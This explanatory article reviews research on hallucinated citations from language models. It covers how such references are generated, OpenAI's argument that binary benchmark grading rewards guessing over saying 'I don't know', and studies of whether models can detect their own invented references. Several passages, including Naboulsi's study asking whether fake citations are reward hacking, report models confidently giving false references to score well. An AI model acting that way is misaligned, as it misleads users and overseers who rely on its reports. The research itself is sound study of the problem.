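# Hallucinated citations in language model outputs and the term "stochastic parrots"

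## What a hallucinated citation is and how a language model comes to write one

A hallucinated citation is a false reference written by a language model. It has authors, a year, a title and a journal in the usual order, but a reader who looks it up finds no such work, or finds a different one. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and produces new text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and a reference to a paper that nobody wrote clearly fits this definition.

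A language model can produce a false citation without anyone intending to deceive. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation for this reason, since the program has no beliefs to misreport and no one to fool. The consequences can still be serious. Judges have fined lawyers whose briefs contained hallucinated citations, as Resnik and Hosseini (2026) recount in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*.

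Some people explain these references by calling the model a "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 to describe language models in general as systems that join word forms by probability, without reference to meaning. People disagree about whether the phrase is a good description of a made-up reference.

### Fabricated, inaccurate and unsupported

In everyday use, "hallucinated citation" covers at least three different failures. Resnik and Hosseini illustrate all of them with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962.

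A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. One example lists Kuhn as the author of a 1998 book, *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century*, which he never wrote. A reader from another field would have little reason to doubt the reference.

An inaccurate reference cites a real work but gets one or more details wrong. A reader given *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by "Tomas" Kuhn, 1963, will still find the book.

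An unsupported citation can have every detail right, but the work it cites doesn't support the claim. For example, someone might give the correct details for Kuhn's 1962 book but cite it for the claim that ethical standards are important for scientific progress, which Kuhn didn't make there.

Resnik and Hosseini use "hallucinated" only for citations of works that do not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks references, instead treats a reference as a set of five items (title, authors, web address or identifier, venue, year) and counts it as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential ones. It does not count formatting errors or incomplete entries. A citation of Kuhn with the year given as 1963 is a minor error under the first definition and could well be a hallucination under the second, so a percentage of "hallucinated citations" means little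 unless the definition is given.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted draw that favours the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its steps:

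p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the standard training score on the same basis. Each token of a real text gets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The score is the sum of these penalties and has no term for whether a paper exists.

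Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce that penalty over an enormous body of text. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a large collection of academic PDFs. Papers have bibliographies, so a model like this is trained on a great many references and learns their form very well. But as OpenAI points out, nothing in pretraining labels a statement as true or false, and the model is given only examples of fluent text.

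Developers then train the model further to make it useful as an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate model answers to sample requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and each is scored either by a second model trained to predict human ratings or by a fixed rule, such as one that checks a sum. None of this helps with references unless a person or a rule looks them up. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), it can even do harm when human ratings penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-formed reply.

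A model that has been through these stages can answer from memory, using what training left in its weights. With retrieval, software also searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the text the model is continuing, which makes the model very likely to write references that appear in them. This helps a good deal, but the model still writes token by token and can depart from those documents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with real search results fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they gave.

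### One reference, field by field

A case from surgery shows how the steps can go wrong. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots for randomised trials that met the criteria of published reviews on the shoulder. One review covered tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on joints). Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, responded with nearly identical titles. Four of the five false titles reproduced in the paper begin "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic", and Bard attributed them to the journal *Arthroscopy*.

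The journal is real. In 2021 it published the review that the request was based on, by Belk, McCarty and four others, whose title begins "Tranexamic acid use in knee and shoulder arthroscopy". Chelli and colleagues recorded what Bard wrote but not the probabilities behind it, so we can only infer how a reference like this might come about.

Suppose the model writes the authors first. The text so far is a request about arthroscopic surgery and tranexamic acid, so surnames common in reference lists on shoulder surgery get a high probability, and the model draws "Belk". Belk was also first author of another 2021 paper, on the biceps tendon, whose second author is Kraeutler. Both "McCarty" and "Kraeutler" are therefore plausible next names. If the model draws "Kraeutler", the rest of the author list is likely to follow the biceps paper.

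The model writes the year next. Both real papers date from 2021, but the request excluded anything published after 2020, so 2019 or 2020 is a likelier continuation than the correct year.

A title that fits the request is likely to start with the drug's name, "Tranexamic acid". The real title continues with "use", but "for" is just as natural and can lead to "the prevention of bleeding". After "in arthroscopic", the text could continue with shoulder surgery, knee surgery or rotator cuff repair, and any of these would sound like a real paper. Four of Bard's five titles share their opening, which suggests that the opening words were highly predictable and the later ones less so.

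After a title containing "arthroscopic", *Arthroscopy* is a very good guess for the journal, and it would be correct for the real review. The volume number depends on the year, so if the year is wrong, the volume is usually wrong too. The citation ends with the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that links to a published work. The model can produce a code in the right format for that journal.

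Each field was a reasonable continuation of the ones before it. The finished reference combines one paper's authors, a title similar to another paper's and a year based on the request, so it matches neither paper. The model did not need to compare the full reference with a list of existing papers at any point.

Real outputs fit this picture fairly well. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models write computer science references from memory. When asked for five references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 46% of titles, 43% of years and 40% of venues right, but only 10.5% of references were entirely right. If the five fields were right or wrong independently of one another, multiplying their rates would give less than 1%, so correct fields tend to occur together in the same references. The model recalls some papers'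 details in full and fills in details for the rest.

The citations a model invents usually resemble real works. Chelli and colleagues print one false reference next to two authentic papers with similar titles and author lists, which the model may have drawn on. *AI misuse of retracted literature* compared three chatbots on stem cell research and found that ChatGPT's false titles were either shortened versions of existing titles or closely related to them, though there were only five false articles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a larger audit across many models, classed 58% of hallucinated citations as probably real works with errors, 31% as near misses, 5% as "distant chimeras" and only 6% as outright fabrications. Distant chimeras made up 37% of the hallucinated citations from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models, against 1 to 3% for nearly every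 other model.

### Why the DOI is the hardest field to guess

Someone who knows a paper's subject can guess at words in its title and at the journal, but a DOI is designed to be much harder to guess. It consists of a prefix identifying the organisation that registered it, a slash, and a suffix that the organisation chooses. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* calls the DOI an "opaque string" from which nobody should infer anything. Crossref, the main registration agency for scholarly publishers, recommends random suffixes in *Constructing your DOIs*, partly so that people and software will not try to predict them.

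Publishers do not always follow that advice. The DOI of the real tranexamic acid review is 10.1016/j.arthro.2020.11.051. A model can learn the first half, because other articles in the journal share it. The date can mislead it, because the DOI gives November 2020 but the article came out in the 2021 volume. Nothing else in the reference determines the final 051, so the model has to guess those digits unless it has memorized them. A reader can still find a paper from a title with one wrong word, but a DOI with one wrong digit leads nowhere or to someone else's paper. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references in mental health. Twelve were dead, and 21 opened unrelated articles.

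The field that is hardest to guess is not always the one most often wrong. In the medical studies, the DOI is the least accurate field, or nearly so. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models web search and found that the DOI ranked second from last in accuracy among nine fields, just above the issue number. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which covers 2,736 references in orthopaedics, the worst field was another arbitrary number, the paper's identifier in the medical database PubMed, which was wrong 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a different pattern.

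| Study and model | References counted | Authors right | Title right | DOI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelli and colleagues, GPT-4 | non-hallucinated only | 87% | 99% | 20% |
| Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o | real works only | 85% | 84% | 62% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, three models with search | all | 91% (first author only) | 81% | 76% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | all | 13% | 40% | 54% |

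All nine of Chen and colleagues' models got the authors wrong more often than the DOI. One possible reason is that a full author list has many names to get wrong. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname instead of just the first, their author score fell by 11 points. Another possible reason is that many computer science papers have a DOI made of a fixed prefix plus the paper's number on a preprint server, and that number appears wherever people link to the paper. The checking method may also matter. Chen and colleagues look up a reference by its DOI first, so a working DOI that belongs to the wrong paper might be counted as a correct DOI with a wrong title. That would help explain how their best model could get more DOIs right than titles.

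### Why researchers study hallucination through references

A reference is easier to check than most other statements a model makes. As Rao and Callison-Burch put it, the DOI either resolves to the correct paper or it does not, and publishers' databases hold the right value for every other field. Most false statements take more work to judge. If a model misdescribes the causes of a war, for example, two historians may disagree about how wrong it is.

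Checking still takes care, because failing to find a paper does not prove that it was never written. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for each reference, then searched for the author list and the title separately, repeated this in other databases, and finally looked through the journal issue in which the paper should have appeared. Chen and colleagues had 108,000 references to check, so they had to automate the process. They matched each reference against OpenAlex, an open index of research, and passed the doubtful cases to a different language model with web search. These cases included papers too new for the index and papers whose preprint and journal versions had different details. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

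An unsupported citation passes every one of these checks. To find one, somebody has to open the paper and compare it with the claim.

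## Theory: why training leads models to guess at references

Language models can get a bibliographic fact wrong even when the question is simple. In 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

Their paper gives two reasons for such answers. Pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it had no way to learn, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. The pretraining argument extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved for a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the whole argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

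### Writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

A large set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts (V) and texts that contain an error (E). A model might have to write a text from this set or judge whether a given one is valid. OpenAI's paper calls the judging task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the texts to judge come from V, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are picked at random from E.

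Any language model can act as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and to reject it otherwise. This judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies mistakes in writing:

- The judge may accept a false text. The model then gives that text a probability above 1/E, which is also how often it will write it. The same text makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.
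- The judge may reject a valid text. Some real facts then sit among the texts that the model considers unlikely. If the model is calibrated, it gives this unlikely group about as much total probability as the group has in the training text. The valid texts in the group can take up very little of that probability, at most 1/E each and V/E together, so the rest goes to errors.

Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

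writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of the training text they make up. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

δ should be small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the pretraining penalty, so training should already have made that correction. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out, though, that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over whole statements.

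The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. The order in which a model writes the authors, year and title can affect which false reference it produces. But a model that produced whole references at once, with the same probabilities, would make just as many errors.

### Facts without a pattern

The difficulty of the judging task depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn from other examples to reject "Greatings". Birthdays don't follow a pattern, and neither do the final digits of many DOIs. If such a fact is missing from the training data, a judge can do no better than guess at random, so its error rate is one half. Doubling that gives a writing error rate close to 1 for these facts.

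The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats answers missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training, when the model can no longer learn them. This is valid because training cannot depend on answers that the data lack.

The next step is to estimate how often a question will concern a missing fact. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper about species. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 300 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30%. The equivalent for a language model is the singleton rate, sr: the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of mentions. This rate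 estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared in the data, which is where the unavoidable errors occur.

OpenAI's theorem for arbitrary facts combines these steps. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers available for a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term 2/E appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for random variation in a finite sample.

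The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each question has a single right answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of the other answers, and there is only one way to write it. The training data contain no errors. Users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. The authors expect real models to do worse where the last two assumptions fail.

Kalai and Vempala's version from 2023 had no questions and no "I don't know". Their model simply writes documents, each with at most one fact, and the bound has the same shape:

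hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. It needs a further assumption, that all the statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

Kalai and colleagues show that adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text is not enough to stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and otherwise gives an answer whether or not it has seen that answer in training. Bibliographies make this worse because authors almost never mark a detail, such as the year, as uncertain.

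### A worked example with DOIs

Some journals' DOIs end in three arbitrary digits, like the 051 at the end of the tranexamic acid review's DOI. If the question is a paper's title and the answer is its three digits, there are 1,000 possible answers, so E is 999 and 2/E is 0.002.

Suppose the training data mention such endings a million times, always with an answer, and 300,000 of those mentions are the only one for their paper. The singleton rate is then 0.30. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the sampling term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is

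0.30 − 0.002 − 0.118 = 0.18

Such a model gets at least 18% of the endings wrong. If δ were 0.05, the figure would be 13%.

The same theorem includes an upper limit. The authors describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer in the training data and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N, which comes to 31% here. With a singleton rate of 30% and δ at zero, the size of the sample makes a big difference to how much the theorem tells us:

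| Mentions in the training data | Sampling term | Calibrated model errs on at least | Memorising method errs on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no useful bound | 43% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 18% | 31% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 28% | 30% |

With enough data, the two limits close in on the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once increased, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when every fact was. The theorem allows for a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. When they made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples,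 hallucination fell by half in some cases. These are very small models of an old type, so the results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for any claim about ChatGPT.

### Are references facts that appear only once?

Kalai and Vempala, who proved the singleton bound, do not think it explains invented references. They argue that researchers publish to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, apart from very recent ones. With a singleton rate near zero, the bound does not rule out a model that makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues say the same in the 2026 article, while noting that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

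Their alternative explanation is that the model is a poor fit for the task. A database stores each title exactly. A neural network has to store titles in the same weights as everything else it learns, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that it may simply lack the capacity. The link between judging and writing still applies in this case. Write opt for the lowest judging error that any setting of the model's weights can achieve. Then

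error rate ≥ 2 × opt − V/E − δ

with the largest V and smallest E if these vary by question. If the network cannot separate real references from false ones, it must also write false ones. But the authors do not estimate opt for references, so we learn why errors might happen and not how many to expect.

Their case for a low singleton rate is also stronger for titles than for other details. A CV almost always gives a paper's title but may omit the issue number or DOI. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training data, as Kalai and Vempala mention, which reduces repetition. The singleton rate could therefore be much higher for DOI endings than for titles, though neither paper counts them.

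A typical request for references also differs from the theorem's questions. Someone who asks for five papers on shoulder surgery will usually accept any five real ones, so a model could answer with the five that appear most often in its training data. The singleton bound therefore applies much less directly to such a request than to a question like "What is the DOI of this paper?"

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

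Developers could train a pretrained model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Yet DeepSeek-V3, a finished assistant, gave three different wrong dates when the OpenAI researchers asked it three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a reference has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing would still score better at 1%. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

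Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

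The authors propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Take a threshold of 75%, where an error costs three points. A reference with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should leave it out. At 90% the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it should give the reference.

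Kalai and colleagues tested how grading might affect a developer's choices by adding a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors for all four, but it also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The researchers also tried putting the scoring rule in the question and adapting the safeguard to pick the better answer when errors carried no penalty. This version improved the scores of all four models.

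This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they are the reason today's models guess. The authors say that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, which seems likely, but they do not measure how much guessing this causes. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* pointed to human raters who dislike "I don't know", and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes the models that score answers during training among the sources of the problem. These raters and scoring models could encourage guessing even if every public leaderboard changed its rules.

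A more direct test is to change the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this in reinforcement learning by giving models some credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, so the reward does affect how much a model guesses. However, the highlighted results come from mathematics problems, and doubtful references may be easier or harder for a model to recognize.

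Web search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over admitting that the search found nothing convincing.

### What proofs of inevitability assume

Some researchers conclude that language models will always hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, for example, argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. OpenAI disagrees, because a model can abstain from answering. Its paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". A library catalogue would be the equivalent system for references.

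The two positions are compatible because the singleton bound applies to calibrated models, and a catalogue that refuses most requests is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Later training can also move a language model away from calibration. OpenAI's paper also summarises proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. For references, the second option is often acceptable, because a reader would rather have a short list that omits some good papers than a long one with false entries.

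So can a model avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting every training statement is true, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse nearly holds: a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. If at most K statements are true and U plausible statements are missing from the training data, then with probability at least 1 − d (for d between K/U and 1),

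hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d × U))

References are an extreme case. Suppose there are 100 million real references and 10 trillion plausible ones that are missing from the training data. If d is 1%, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.00001/0.01, or 0.999. If 20% of a model's references were new to it, at least 19.98% of its references would be false.

The proof assumes that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. This assumption is too strong for references, because some authors are much more likely than others to have written about a given drug. Still, very few plausible combinations of authors, title, journal and year belong to a real paper, so a better guess at the authors doesn't help much.

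The result also suggests why Miao and Kearns could reduce hallucination by damaging calibration. Giving training examples extra weight presumably shifted probability towards statements the model had already seen, making it less likely to generate new ones. There is no reason to expect other kinds of miscalibration to reduce hallucination.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. However, they counted a generated text as a hallucination when a judge did not recognise it as a review, which is very different from a false citation. They also point out that feedback could break the link, since a system that checks its outputs can produce new statements and discard the false ones. A good summary of a paper may use words that nobody has written before, so new sentences are often useful. But a model loses little by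 copying references from a catalogue, because invented ones are almost never useful.

### Predictions for references

If these arguments are right, models should make more mistakes about papers that the training data rarely mention. OpenAI's paper contrasts the title of Einstein's dissertation, which large models seldom get wrong, with the title of Kalai's. For the same reason, models should make more mistakes about papers published shortly before the end of their training data, and without search they can only guess at later ones. Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar medical topics test a version of this prediction.

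Arbitrary details, such as issue numbers and the ends of DOIs, should be wrong more often than details that follow a pattern. The medical studies mostly fit this prediction, but Chen and colleagues' computer science references do not.

Models that earn credit for abstaining should give fewer references and invent a smaller share of them. This prediction depends on the model having a usable signal that a reference is doubtful. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' answers and in their internal activity.

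The singleton bound and the capacity explanation both predict more errors on obscure papers, so finding such errors would not show which is right. Comparing error rates for papers that the training data mention twice, ten times and a hundred times would help. The bound does not force a model to make errors on any of these papers, since none is a singleton. If errors fell gradually as the number of mentions rose, that would point to limited capacity or incomplete learning. Researchers would need a model whose training data they can search.

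## Tests of whether a model can tell that a reference is invented

To find out whether a model has any signal that a reference is doubtful, some researchers question it again about what it wrote, and others measure its internal activity.

### Asking who wrote the paper

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) applies a police interviewing method to references. Police question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because it is hard for people to agree on details they did not see. Similarly, a model can easily answer "yes" every time someone asks whether an invented paper exists, but it is much less likely to name the same authors every time someone asks who wrote it.

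The researchers picked 200 topics in computer science and asked six models for five existing titles on each, or 1,000 titles per model. They then searched for each exact title on Bing and counted it as hallucinated if nothing came up. They checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong year would not count as hallucinated. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 46.8%, followed by ChatGPT at 59.6%. GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 ranged from 66% to 77%.

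Each model then answered questions about its own titles in separate sessions. For the direct test, it was asked whether the paper existed, in three wordings, ten times each, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect test, it was asked three times who the authors were, and it then estimated how far the lists overlapped. In one example, the model answered that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

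The usual measure for such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen real reference scores better than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect question, which asks about a reference's authors, reached 0.878, and the best direct question, which asks whether the reference exists, reached 0.887. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

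Some invented references pass the test because the model's answers about them agree. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. A title that close to a famous book's makes one pair of names very likely, whether or not the title exists. The test measures how concentrated the model's guesses are. It can also reject a real reference when the model reproduces the title but cannot name its authors.

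Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models often have enough information to avoid false references, so changing how they generate text might help even without new training. They also say their method is too expensive to be practical. All six models are now several generations old, so their hallucination rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Repeating the request and comparing models

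A simpler check is to repeat the original request and see which references come back. M.Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, tested this in March 2026 in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, using ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Naser counts seven developers but lists only these six. Most of the models are small or mid-sized, and Naser left out the strongest available.

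Naser asked each model to list from memory at least eight papers on each of about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. One version of the request asked for the most important and influential papers, and another asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser ran every request three times. In a separate task, the models picked five papers from a supplied list. Naser collected 69,557 citations in total and compared them with three publication databases.

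The comparison gave each citation up to 100 points, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. A citation with fewer than 80 points counted as hallucinated. This rule is strict. When a different model with web search checked 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real papers. Lowering the threshold to 65 changes the results a great deal:

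| Model | Citations | Hallucinated, under 80 points | Hallucinated, under 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
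| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% therefore includes many inaccurate references to real papers. The lower threshold probably gives a better estimate of how many references were fabricated.

Every model hallucinated more often when asked for recent papers than when asked for influential ones. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones. The gap was 12 points for GPT-5-mini and 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Rates also differed by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Both patterns fit the prediction that models make more errors about papers that their training data rarely mention, though nobody counted how often the training data mentioned these papers.

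Across all models and requests, however, 42% of citations counted as hallucinated. This is lower than the rate for either kind of request from memory, so the total must include the papers that models picked from supplied lists, where inventing one is much harder. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many citations as most of the other models. If it picked five papers from each list as instructed, those picks would make up about 3,000 of its 3,555 citations. In that case, its low overall rate may be a very poor measure of how well it cites from memory.

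Repetition across runs was a good filter for invented citations. Citations that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave in only one. Agreement between models worked even better. Titles were real 16.5% of the time when only one model gave them, 87.4% when two did, and 95.6% when three or more did.

Naser's explanation, much like that of Agrawal and colleagues, is that a well-known paper keeps a high probability from one run to the next, while an invented one is drawn from many similar possibilities. The agreement figures may be too high, though, because if they include the supplied lists, some models agreed by choosing from the same real papers. Related models also overlap more than others. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%, so a title given by both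 GPT-5 models is weaker evidence that the paper exists than a title given by two unrelated models.

Both filters also discard real papers that appear only once, which may include the obscure ones that a researcher most needs help finding. Neither can catch an error that many models have learned from the same source.

### Answers without a request for citations

Naser also ran a control in which the models explained each topic under instructions that included the sentence "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that prompts induce hallucinated citations, rather than the models having an intrinsic tendency to produce them. The control can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the models can obey an instruction not to cite, and they might behave differently if the prompt left the choice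 to them.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, made a better comparison. In the main experiment, twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and some trained further, answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, with and without a request for citations. The request increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the versions with further training than in those without it.

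Asking for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for errors, so Naboulsi compared it with asking only for an answer of similar length. Asking for citations still had an extra effect. Its direction is clear but its size is uncertain, at 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered one.

A third of the questions asked about things that do not exist, so they had no correct citation. One version of the prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they almost never did. So even if a model has a signal that a reference is doubtful, it may not act on it. That would fit the argument about grading, but Naboulsi points out that the models might just be following the instruction to cite. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the reward during training.

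### How a model comes to answer or decline

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with a particular property of the text. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of this kind for familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They identified these patterns using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine",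 and another for the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". The same two components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

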